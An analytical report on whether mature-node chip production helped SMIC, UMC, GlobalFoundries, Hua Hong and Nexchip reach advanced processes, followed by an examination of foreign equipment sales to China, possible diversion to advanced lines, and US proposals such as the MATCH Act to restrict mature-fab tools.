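Company histories do not show that foundries with more mature production go further in advanced processes. In 2018, Taiwan's UMC made more mature wafers than SMIC but gave up on processes below 12nm. SMIC reached 7nm in 2021 after making few wafers at 28nm and even fewer at 14nm, and most of its 28nm expansion came later. Hua Hong's group ran a 28nm line for years before beginning work on 7nm in 2025, with help from Huawei.

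| Foundry | Wafers a year, in 8-inch equivalents | Smallest process | Research spending | Why it stopped or went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMC | 7 million (2018) | 14nm (2017) | $430 million, 9% of revenue (2018) | Low expected return |
| GlobalFoundries | 4.5 million (2020) | 12nm (2018) | $930 million, 15% (2018) | High cost of 7nm, few customers |
| SMIC | 5 million (2019), 9.7 million (2025) | N+3, an improved 7nm (2025) | $690 million, 22% (2019) | State backing, customers cut off from TSMC |
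| Hua Hong Grace | 7.6 million (late 2026 rate) | 40nm | $230 million, 11% (2024) | Specialty chips; a sister company is preparing 7nm |
| Nexchip | 3 million (2024) | 28nm, developed in 2026 | $180 million, 14% (2024) | Still moving to smaller nodes |

These figures are approximate. SMIC's wafer counts include its advanced lines, and Hua Hong Grace's research spending predates a large acquisition in 2026.

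### Why UMC and GlobalFoundries stopped

UMC began producing 14nm chips in 2017, having licensed some of the FinFET technology from IBM. In August 2018 it said it would not develop anything below 12nm and would try to earn a better return on its existing processes.

GlobalFoundries made the same choice that month from a stronger technical position. It had dropped its own 14nm process in 2014 and licensed Samsung's, but in 2015 it took over IBM's chip business, along with many experienced process engineers. With their help it developed a 7nm process and installed EUV scanners, then shelved the project shortly before production. Its managers said the reasons were financial, not technical. Few customers planned to move to 7nm, and a competitive production line would have cost billions of dollars more.

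The more wafers a foundry sells on a new process, the less of the development cost each wafer has to cover. If a process costs $2 billion to develop, a foundry that sells 2 million wafers on it has to recover $1,000 from each, while one that sells 200,000 has to recover $10,000, roughly what TSMC charged for an entire 7nm wafer. TSMC spent about $2.9 billion on research in 2018, three times as much as GlobalFoundries and nearly seven times as much as UMC, and it could spread the cost over far more wafers.

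UMC sold working 14nm chips, so its engineers had not reached the limit of their ability when it stopped developing more advanced processes. It stopped because the return was too low. Skill still affected that return, because slow development was one reason it was so low. UMC reached both 28nm and 14nm two to three years after TSMC, by which time TSMC had recovered much of its investment and could cut prices. A faster company would have earned more from the same process.

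A large mature business did not lead either company to more advanced processes, and its profits may have made it easier for both to stop developing them. UMC's gross margin rose from 15% in 2018 to 45% in 2022, although the pandemic chip shortage accounts for much of the increase.

### SMIC reached 7nm before it had much volume at 28nm

SMIC had foreign help with its 28nm process. In December 2014 it made its first 28nm phone processors for the American chip designer Qualcomm, six months after the companies announced they would work together on the process, according to Qualcomm (2014). The chips were in mainstream phones by August 2015, according to SMIC (2015).

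For years afterwards, SMIC made very few 28nm chips. In the fourth quarter of 2018, they brought in only about 5% of its wafer revenue. SMIC (2019) reported total revenue of $788 million that quarter, so 28nm chips brought in roughly $40 million. At $2,500 to $3,000 a wafer, that is about 5,000 wafers a month, or a twentieth of what SMIC now plans for its Beijing project alone.

Volume at 14nm was even lower. The process entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2019 and contributed 1% of wafer revenue that quarter, according to SMIC. That is about $8 million, or fewer than 1,000 wafers a month.

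In October 2020, a Chinese chip designer completed the first tape-out on N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process, according to Wccftech's *Chinese SMIC Finishes Tape Out Of Its First Stage 7nm Equivalent Node*. A tape-out is when a finished design is sent to be made as a prototype. Tom's Hardware dates SMIC's first 7nm chips on the market to 2021. SMIC had taken five years to move from 28nm to 14nm, but took less than two to move from 14nm to 7nm.

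| SMIC process | First production | Known early use | Similar TSMC process | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | December 2014 | Qualcomm phone processors | 2011 | 3 years |
| 14nm | Late 2019 | Huawei phone processors | 2015 (16nm) | 4 years |
| N+1 (7nm) | 2021 | Cryptocurrency mining chips | 2018 | 3 years |
| N+2 (7nm) | 2023 | Huawei phone processors | 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 (improved 7nm) | 2025 | Huawei phone processors | 2020 (N6) | 5 years |

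SMIC planned 14nm capacity of 15,000 wafers a month. If it had run at that rate for the 18 months before N+1 chips appeared, it would have made 270,000 wafers. The real number must be much smaller, because the line took a year to build up and the United States cut off Huawei, its main customer, in September 2020. The share of SMIC's revenue from 28nm and smaller processes then fell from about 15% to 5% in a single quarter. TSMC had probably made well over a million wafers at 16nm before it started selling 7nm chips.

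The recent 28nm expansion could not have led to N+1 either, because SMIC's four large new projects reached volume production only after N+1 was on sale. Mature chips and rising prices produced SMIC's record results in the third quarter of 2021, according to Global Times' *SMIC reports record high revenue and gross margin in Q3* (2021).

The new fabs may have helped SMIC develop N+2 and N+3, but the timing of those processes offers little evidence of it. SMIC's total capacity has more than doubled since 2020, while its lag behind TSMC has grown from about three years to five. Export controls are an obvious reason for the longer lag, which might have been longer still without the extra mature production.

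N+3 is also less advanced than early descriptions of it as a 5nm process suggested. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) and measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6 and about 138 million for its first 5nm process. They also found that N+3's fins were taller, narrower and less rounded than those of N6, though they examined only a handful of cross-sections. SMIC seems to have become good at making fins, the part of the process for which 28nm production offers the least preparation.

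### Output and yield in 2026

Estimates of SMIC's advanced output differ by more than a factor of two. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put its capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called the estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that China's entire output at this level was below 20,000 wafers a month and that the country aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because the first measures capacity and the second measures actual output. According to TrendForce, SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million 8-inch equivalents a month, or about 470,000 12-inch wafers. Advanced chips therefore accounted for between 4% and 10% of it.

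Huawei's AI processors probably use only a small part of advanced capacity, even on the lower estimate. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI processors in 2026, including about 1.07 million of the new Ascend 950. Each 950 has two main dies (pieces of silicon) of roughly 400 square millimetres each, and a 12-inch wafer has room for about 140 of these dies. If 58% of the dies work, Huawei needs about 2,000 wafers a month for the 950. If only 20% work, it needs about 6,000. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gives most of its advanced capacity to smaller phone processors, which make better business sense while yields are poor.

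That makes it harder to say what is holding back China's AI chips. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues blame a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7nm capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both explanations could be right if SMIC gives Huawei priority, because Huawei would then be short of memory and its smaller competitors short of wafers.

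The published yields are all second-hand, and they cover chips of different sizes:

| Chip | Reported yield | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Nearly 40%, with a target of 60% | Financial Times, early 2025 |
| Huawei AI processors | 30% | Morgan Stanley, 2025 |
| Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg |

Tsai and Li relay the first figure in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Zafar relays the second in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, and Tom's Hardware relays the third. The 910C figure is a particularly uncertain guide to SMIC's ability because many of the processor's dies came from TSMC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues.

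Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Epoch AI notes that the 910C had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, compared with about 400 for the 950. If the 910C's 40% yield applied to each die, the simple yield formula would imply 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the smaller die size alone would raise yield from 40% to 58%.

No reliable yield figure for N+3 has appeared. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that yields on large dies would be too low for N+3 to be viable for data centre processors. But Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3 and that one version was in mass production by early 2026. SMIC can evidently make such chips in quantity, but the cost is unclear.

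### Recruits, equipment and Huawei's orders

Many observers credit SMIC's rapid progress to Liang Mong Song, a former TSMC research director who later worked at Samsung when it introduced its 14nm process. Liang became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and 14nm production began two years later. In a December 2020 letter to the board offering to resign, Liang wrote that a team of more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28nm to 7nm in about three years, work that would normally take ten or more. Liang had an interest in making this claim, but the dates are consistent with it. Liang stayed at SMIC. *SMIC's unspoken mission and Huawei's 5G smartphone chips* (Liang and Lin) describes how the company virtually stopped discussing its advanced processes in public after 2021 and talked about its mature expansion instead.

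This work on advanced processes may also have helped mature production. Futu's *SMIC Q4*, from an investors' news service, reports that SMIC's 28nm yield also improved rapidly after Liang arrived. SMIC's first 28nm process had used the older silicon gate, and the company was still having trouble with the high-k metal gate that 14nm requires. A team brought in to develop FinFETs would have had to fix that problem anyway.

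Liang built on work already under way at SMIC, which had been developing a 14nm process since 2015 in a joint venture with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec. SMIC had also hired from TSMC since its early days, and in 2005 and 2009 it settled lawsuits in which TSMC accused it of taking trade secrets. But GlobalFoundries had IBM's engineers and still stopped developing more advanced processes, so expertise alone does not explain why SMIC continued.

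Foreign equipment was essential, but it doesn't explain the difference between the companies either. SMIC makes 7nm chips with ASML's immersion scanners, and Patel and colleagues describe how it stockpiled machines before each round of export controls. UMC could buy the same scanners freely, and GlobalFoundries already had EUV scanners.

SMIC differs most clearly from UMC and GlobalFoundries in its customers. UMC and GlobalFoundries would have had to win 7nm orders away from TSMC, whose process was better and cheaper. SMIC doesn't have to compete with TSMC for many of its advanced orders, because American rules prevent TSMC from supplying Huawei and several other Chinese designers. These customers will accept a process that is years behind and leaves most of the large dies on each wafer defective. The Chinese government wants the chips too. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and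 two toolmakers at the centre of a new effort to make China self-reliant in semiconductors, according to the think tank CSIS.

Huawei's orders cannot explain the start of the 7nm programme. The first N+1 tape-out came only a month after Huawei lost access to TSMC, so most of the development must have happened earlier. Huawei did give SMIC a reason to develop N+1, first used for simple mining chips, into N+2 and N+3. Most plausibly, recruits and foreign machines got SMIC to 7nm, and Huawei and the state made it worthwhile to continue. Two decades of mature production gave SMIC working fabs and trained staff, but UMC had both as well and did not develop a 7nm process.

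### Hua Hong and Nexchip

Hua Hong and Nexchip are a more direct test because both grew on mature chips first. Hua Hong is a state-owned group with two foundry businesses. Hua Hong Grace, the listed company, specialises in power chips, microcontrollers and memory. Huali Microelectronics makes logic chips in Shanghai, at 40nm to 55nm in Fab 5 and at 28nm and 22nm in Fab 6.

Hua Hong Grace shipped 1.911 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the third quarter of 2026, including Fab 5's output, according to its *华虹宏力半导体有限公司二零二六年第三季度业绩公布* (2026). That is an annual rate of 7.6 million, one and a half times what SMIC shipped in the year it started making 14nm chips. Yet Hua Hong Grace's main technical news of 2026 was that a low-power 40nm process had reached stable mass production (Li, 2026, *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process*). SMIC was making 28nm chips more than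 a decade earlier. Hua Hong Grace's customers mostly want better power and memory chips, so it has had little reason to follow SMIC to more advanced processes.

The group's 7nm project is at Fab 6. Huali had tried to move to a smaller node before. In January 2020 the group said its 14nm process worked from start to finish, with a yield of about 25% on memory test chips, but no significant commercial production followed. Work on 7nm began in 2025, in collaboration with Huawei and with support from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026). The Chinese AI chip designer Biren has used the line for a tape-out.

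Huali may not have developed the 7nm process itself. Reuters could not determine how it had acquired the technology, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* considered it plausible that the company was adopting SMIC's. In June, Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders. They gave no source, but a licence would explain how Huali could go from 22nm to 7nm without selling a significant number of 14nm chips. Nikkei also reported that central and local governments were pressing Hua Hong to join the advanced effort.

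If SMIC did supply the process, Huali's experience with mature chips did not produce it but could still help Huali use it. Fab 6 already has engineers who run immersion scanners and build high-k metal gates. A fab that makes only power chips would find the same process much harder to adopt.

Huawei reportedly planned to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026). The April halt on American equipment shipments covered Fab 6 and a second site, Fab 8a, believed to be still under construction. The public evidence of progress so far is a test chip and the target of a few thousand wafers a month. There has been no teardown of a commercial product like those that confirmed SMIC's processes.

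Hua Hong Grace's purchase of Huali does not necessarily mean that the listed company is moving to 7nm, because Fab 6 appears to remain outside it. Chen (2026) reported in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* that the company completed the share issue for a 97.5% stake in September 2026. According to TrendForce, the deal covers Fab 5. When Hua Hong Grace described its factories afterwards, it included only one 12-inch fab in Shanghai.

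Nexchip has moved to smaller nodes one step at a time. Powerchip, a Taiwanese foundry, co-founded it in 2015 and supplied its early technology. Nexchip started with 150nm display drivers in 2017 and finished developing a 28nm process in March 2026, which puts it roughly where SMIC was in 2014. Later that month it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, partly to help fund expansion, according to The Next Web's *China's third-largest chip foundry just filed for a Hong Kong listing* (2026).

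Nexchip's history is the best evidence that mature production can lead to smaller nodes. The company moved through several generations in nine years, selling chips at each. But all of those generations use planar transistors, so its progress is little evidence of whether mature production helps a foundry make the harder step to FinFETs.

### Is mature volume sufficient, necessary or helpful?

Large mature volume is not enough to lead a foundry to advanced processes. UMC and GlobalFoundries had plenty of it and stopped developing more advanced nodes, and Hua Hong Grace has more than SMIC had in 2019 but is still at 40nm. Vanguard in Taiwan and Tower in Israel have made mature chips for decades without moving to FinFETs. These companies mostly chose not to go further, so experience with mature chips may still help a company that wants to. But their histories show that a government cannot infer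 a foundry's future processes from its present volume.

It is harder to judge whether mature volume is necessary. SMIC's history suggests that a company does not need high volume at 28nm or 14nm to make 7nm chips. But SMIC, TSMC, Samsung and Intel had all made older chips for many years before they reached 7nm, so some production experience may be indispensable. Rapidus, a Japanese firm founded in 2022, is a better test because it is starting at an advanced node. It made working 2nm transistors in July 2025 with technology from IBM, but making a prototype is much easier than manufacturing a product with a good yield.

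A similar test is under way in China. Nikkei reported that PengXinWei, a young chipmaker linked to Huawei, has become a base for Huawei's research and pilot production, and that another, Dongguan Guangmao, is aiming for processes below 10nm. Neither has a large mature business. If they reach good yields quickly, that would show that a few experienced engineers and a transferred process can largely replace years of mature production.

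The cases are consistent with mature production helping, as the estimates of carry-over suggest, but five companies are too few to measure how much, and they differ in funding, customers and access to technology. The most informative comparison may be between Fab 6 and the new Huawei-linked plants, especially if they use versions of the same process. If yields improve faster at Fab 6, and its staff and machines are broadly comparable with those of the new plants, that would be the first good evidence that years at 28nm help a foundry at 7nm.

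## Foreign equipment that can serve either kind of fab

SMIC reached 7nm with foreign machines, many of which would also suit a 28nm line. Fabs etch, coat and clean wafers at every node, so toolmakers sell the same models to mature-node and advanced-node customers. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls such equipment "node-agnostic". It distinguishes these tools from more than three dozen types that only advanced production needs, whose export to anywhere in China the United States controls. Exporters of American node-agnostic tools need a licence only when the buyer is on the Entity List or makes advanced chips, because a wider rule would also hold back mature production.

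### Four machines at 28nm and 7nm

ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner can print the densest layers of a 28nm chip, and it can also make 7nm chips. ASML rates it at 275 wafers an hour, with an alignment error of up to 2.5nm between machines. The NXT:2100i, the best model that Chinese companies bought before the Dutch government restricted it, processes 295 wafers an hour with an error of up to 1.3nm. The older scanner is only 7% slower, but its larger error matters when a layer needs two exposures, because a 20nm gap between lines could be off by 2.5nm rather than 1.3nm.

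Repeated exposures reduce a scanner's wafer output more than the difference in rated speed does. Suppose a 28nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures. ASML counts 34 for a 7nm wafer, so the same scanner could process less than a third as many 7nm wafers. ASML told the House Select Committee on the CCP that even its better immersion models could reach 3–5nm only alongside advanced etching and deposition equipment, with a yield that "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

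A plasma etcher, which removes material with electrically charged gas, also works at both nodes. Engineers can change the gas, pressure and power to suit a new process. But with self-aligned quadruple patterning, a layer that needed one main etch at 28nm may need about five. Small variations also matter more. If the centre of a wafer etches 2% faster than its edge, the height of a 120nm fin varies by more than 2nm, and the transistor's current varies with it. Toolmakers can often fit a newer chamber, power supply or control software to an installed etcher, so a ban on new machines would not by itself stop a fab from improving the etchers it has.

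Whether a mature fab has deposition tools that an advanced fab could use depends on its process. A 28nm line with a high-k metal gate already has machines for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in cycles of roughly 0.1nm. The same machines can coat the sides of a fin, or the temporary ridges in self-aligned patterning. They are slow, and a 7nm line needs many more of them per wafer because a 15nm patterning film takes about 150 cycles, compared with about 20 for a 2nm gate film. A 55nm line with a silicon oxide gate may have no atomic layer deposition machines.

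Inspection tools lose the most capability when moved from mature-node to advanced-node production. An optical tool shines light on the wafer and detects light that scatters unexpectedly. When a particle is much smaller than the wavelength, the light it scatters is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters one sixty-fourth as much. The fab can scan more finely, but halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels and, at the same reading speed, the scan time. A machine bought for 28nm can still check the coarser layers of a 7nm chip, but it will miss some of the defects that ruin the finest layers. Electron-beam tools can detect those defects, but they are far too slow to scan every wafer.

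A 7nm line also needs some equipment that a 28nm line doesn't, such as tools that fill very narrow contacts with metal and tools that measure the shape of a fin. At about 5nm, production becomes difficult without EUV scanners, and making the transistors that replace FinFETs at around 3nm requires etchers that can remove silicon-germanium without damaging silicon. Controls on these specialised machines mainly limit how small a Chinese foundry's features can be. Once the foundry has a working process, its supply of machines that can serve either kind of fab limits how many advanced wafers it can make.

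### What China has bought

China has been the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment since 2020. In the table below, the totals come from the industry association SEMI and include foreign-owned fabs in China. The other figures come from data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80–85% of the world market. Their 2022 revenue is calculated from the committee's finding that it rose 66% in two years.

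| Year | Equipment spending in China | Five toolmakers' revenue from China | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | | |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | | |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | About $23 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | | 45% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $38 billion | 70% |

The toolmakers' figures include servicing as well as new machines. China accounted for 39% of the five companies' worldwide revenue in 2024, up from about a quarter in 2022. The share reached 44% at Tokyo Electron and was 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Multiplying these percentages by each company's annual revenue gives a rough split of the $38 billion by supplier. Lam's figure is derived from the committee's data, and KLA's is the remainder.

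| Toolmaker | Country | Main products | Revenue from China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | $11.6 billion |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching, ion implantation | $9.8 billion |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning | $6.3 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition, cleaning | $5.8 billion |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | $4.5 billion |

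American companies made a little over half of these sales, ASML about 30% and Tokyo Electron 15%. Nearly 60% of the money went to the three companies that mainly sell etching, deposition, cleaning and related tools, although lithography attracts most of the political attention.

ASML's sales to China fell more slowly after 2024 than the company had expected. Early in 2025 it forecast that China would account for a little over 25% of its system sales that year, but the actual share was about a third. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

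### How much was for mature capacity?

No published count separates machines in production from machines in storage, but scanner sales allow a rough check. ASML sold 81 immersion scanners worldwide in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024. The committee's percentages imply that about 21, 56 and 90 of them went to China, nearly 170 in total.

An NXT:1980i running nonstop at its rated speed would make 198,000 exposures a month. If it achieves 40% of that, to allow for maintenance, test wafers and slower exposures, it would make about 80,000, enough for 8,000 wafers a month at 28nm if each needs ten. The 90 scanners sold to China in 2024 could therefore process 720,000 such wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity across all nodes is equivalent to nearly 500,000 wafers a month. Chinese foundries did not add close to 720,000 wafers a month of 28nm capacity in a year, so most of these scanners must have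 had some other purpose.

Memory production probably accounts for many of the immersion machines. CXMT's DRAM needs repeated immersion exposures, and South Korean companies also make memory in China. Timing also explains some of the increase in sales to China. Several toolmakers told the House Select Committee on the CCP that their Chinese sales jumped in 2023 and 2024 because customers elsewhere had cut spending, which freed machines for Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022.

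Other evidence suggests stockpiling. ASML could ship its newer immersion models under existing licences until the end of 2023, and that December China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. In 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled, while orders for the newly restricted NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Buyers switching between models explain only part of the increase in NXT:1980i orders, because the total number of immersion scanners going to China also rose by more than 30 that year.

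Purchases of dry scanners are a better sign of real mature-node expansion than purchases of immersion scanners. Dry scanners print coarser layers, without a film of water, and are of little use for the densest layers of a 7nm chip, so a company worried about losing access to 7nm has less reason to hoard them. China's share of ASML's dry scanners rose from 36% in 2022 to 64% in 2024. Mature fabs therefore probably account for most of the dry scanners and much of the ordinary etching and deposition equipment, but only a minority of the immersion scanners.

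An advanced line needs few scanners. At 34 exposures a wafer, the scanner in the example could support about 2,400 wafers a month at 7nm. The 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues attributed to SMIC at the end of 2025 would require about 19 scanners, and China's reported target of 100,000 would require about 43. If each scanner were half as productive, the target would require 85, which is half the number China bought in three years. Most of those scanners are in use elsewhere, but reallocating a small share of them could greatly increase advanced output.

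### Evidence that equipment has crossed over

The House Select Committee on the CCP documents the buyers better than any other part of its case. SMIC's Beijing operation was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. So were the flash memory maker YMTC and three companies that the committee links to Huawei: SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn. Four of the toolmakers also had other SMIC subsidiaries among their main customers. One was SMIC South, which runs the company's processes at 14nm and below.

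SMIC South's presence on the list shows that at least one foreign toolmaker was an important supplier to an advanced producer. It isn't evidence that anyone diverted a machine from a mature fab, because SMIC South bought in its own name and the period the list covers includes months before the October 2022 controls.

The US Commerce Department approved 57% of two toolmakers' applications for licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. One company applied for 196 licences between January 2021 and December 2024. The department approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without a decision, while 32 were still pending. Over a similar period, it approved 39 of the other company's 66 applications and denied five. The committee did not learn which machines the licences covered, but thinks they were very likely not for tools specific to advanced production. The licences could still have covered node-agnostic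 tools, and SMIC began selling 7nm chips during those years.

In 2024 the five toolmakers sold about $5 billion of equipment, or 13% of their revenue from China, to companies already on a US government list. This figure does not measure how much equipment is in advanced production, because one of the lists restricts only investment, another records links to the Chinese military, and listed companies such as SMIC also run large mature fabs.

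The claim that Chinese companies have moved machines from mature lines to advanced ones is an inference. The committee writes that China "could be diverting" NXT:1980i scanners and that buyers acquired them "purportedly" for mature fabs, but it doesn't trace any machine from one line to another. It says it did not look for illegal activity, and it accuses no toolmaker of breaking the law. All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

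The Commerce Department came closer to an official finding in April 2026, when it halted shipments to Hua Hong's Fab 6, evidently because it thought American machines there could end up serving a 7nm line. It acted through private letters, so the evidence behind the decision is not public.

### Why officials struggle to police end use

An end-use rule depends on what a machine will make, which officials cannot tell from the machine itself. A fab that develops a 7nm process beside its 28nm one, as Fab 6 has reportedly done, does not have to move any equipment to make the more advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends putting tracking devices on some tools. These would show that a scanner had moved from Beijing to Shanghai, but not that it had stayed in place and started printing a different chip. The committee also wants toolmakers to inspect their customers' fabs routinely.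 Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the change, because a 7nm wafer goes through the scanner many more times than a 28nm one.

Shared ownership creates another gap. SwaySure and PST belong to the same Shenzhen state company as PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked chipmaker. The United States put PengXinWei on the Entity List in December 2022 but did not add SwaySure and PST until December 2024. In the two years between, American toolmakers could sell SwaySure and PST equipment that they needed a licence to sell to PengXinWei. Similarly, the memory maker CXMT has a sister company in Beijing, CXJD, which was on none of the US lists and bought from all five toolmakers.

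Lam's sales are consistent with the idea that when the US lists one Chinese company, business moves to another. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a US list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the wider group of companies on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suggests that the newer customers were taking over the older ones' work, but it says only that Lam "may have" shifted its sales. A boom in Chinese orders could have produced similar figures.

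In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one, but that November it suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would not have linked SwaySure to PengXinWei, because neither owned the other. Extending it to companies that share a state owner with a listed company would cover most of the industry, since majority state-owned companies provided 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

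### Proposals to restrict mature fabs

A country-wide ban would spare officials from finding out what each fab makes. The House Select Committee on the CCP suggests the broadest version, a presumption of denial for every machine that can process 12-inch wafers. Officials would grant a licence only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantity. The committee argues that toolmakers can redesign a machine to fall just outside a technical threshold but can't design around the size of the wafer. The ban would affect most fabs working at around 90nm and below, including those that make only display drivers or automotive chips. The committee wants it both to prevent diversion and to stop China gaining market share in mature chips. The committee would also have the government list any Chinese logic chipmaker working at 45nm or below.

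The MATCH Act is narrower. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that the bill's equipment ban applies separately from its restrictions on five named companies. Nexchip is not one of the five, so a mature fab it runs could still buy an ordinary etcher but not an immersion scanner. Officials could add to the banned equipment later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a draft from shortly before the bill's introduction, gives them 60 days to list the relevant machines and fabs and requires a review every year.

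Sponsors have since dropped the blanket ban on one type of etching tool and given allies more choice about how to comply. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would accept either country-wide controls or "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". The ban on servicing has also become weaker. According to Faisal, under the version that congressional negotiators were discussing in December, ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

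The House bill, H.R. 8170, and its Senate counterpart, S. 4281, had not reached a floor vote when TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* described them after the April committee vote. Their supporters then turned to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. However, Senator Gallego's objection still left the MATCH Act's place in the defence bill uncertain early on 8 December. IO+ reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

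### Would a wider ban work?

Supporters of a wider ban argue that the present rules are too easy to avoid. Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate bill, calls them "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). A country-wide ban on immersion scanners would stop new ones from reaching an advanced line through a mature fab.

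China's dependence on foreign suppliers is the best evidence supporters of a ban have that it would hurt China. Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market in 2023, and by October 2025 none had produced a commercially viable immersion scanner. The House Select Committee on the CCP claims that without foreign equipment China's advanced production "would grind to a halt".

That claim is too strong if it refers to new machines alone. China's installed scanners can work for many years, and it bought nearly 170 between 2022 and 2024, more than its advanced lines appear to need. A ban on new scanners would limit expansion in the long term, especially if memory makers and foundries had to compete for the existing ones. Cutting off spare parts and servicing would have a quicker effect, because scanners need both regularly. The December compromise on servicing may therefore have weakened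 the most powerful part of the bill.

An outright ban on servicing would remove toolmakers' staff from Chinese fabs, and they are the foreigners best placed to notice if a 28nm line started making 7nm chips.

The most immediate objection to a wider ban is lost sales. The five toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, and a ban covering all 12-inch equipment would put most of that revenue at risk. The MATCH Act would cost less, up to $9 billion for ASML according to an estimate IO+ reported earlier in the year. The committee replies that customers would build the same fabs in other countries. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said in 2022 that excluding China would not change the company's outlook for 2030 very much, but he said this before China's share of the five toolmakers' revenue rose from a quarter to 39%. The committee's argument may hold for fabs that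 serve world demand, but not for machines that Chinese companies bought as a precaution, since nobody elsewhere would need to replace those orders.

Allied governments could undermine a ban by refusing to adopt it. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon, none of which is American, as the bill's main targets. The Dutch prime minister and trade minister have promised to do "everything in their power" to have the proposal scrapped, according to IO+. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on such controls rather than impose them on one another.

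Sales since 2022 show why the allies' cooperation matters. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies already on a US list fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to those companies more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. The United States could claim jurisdiction over ASML and Tokyo Electron's machines because almost any complex tool contains a chip made with American technology. But if it forced the allies to comply, it might lose their help with enforcement, including inspections and information about customers.

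A ban on equipment for mature fabs would also come at a bad time for chip buyers, who depend on Chinese foundries for most new 12-inch mature capacity and may face a shortage from 2027. The committee recognises the risk to supply and suggests that the United States could keep allowing servicing of existing mature lines that pose no major security threat. This would protect current output but not the extra capacity that buyers may need.

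A complete ban's effect on Chinese toolmakers is the hardest to predict. Their share of the home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, when the controls covered only some machines and buyers. The ban would open the rest of that market to them, worth over $40 billion at 2024 spending. But the House Select Committee on the CCP expects a ban to slow them down. In its view, partial controls let them replace foreign machines one type at a time and improve their own in busy fabs full of foreign equipment, while a complete ban would make them replace everything at once, with fewer new fabs to sell to.

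The committee's argument is most convincing for lithography, because SMIC was still testing a prototype DUV scanner from the Chinese company Yuliangsheng in 2025. Chinese toolmakers already sell etching and cleaning machines, and a mature-node fab that could no longer buy foreign ones would have a strong reason to try them.

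## How mature fabs help Chinese toolmakers improve

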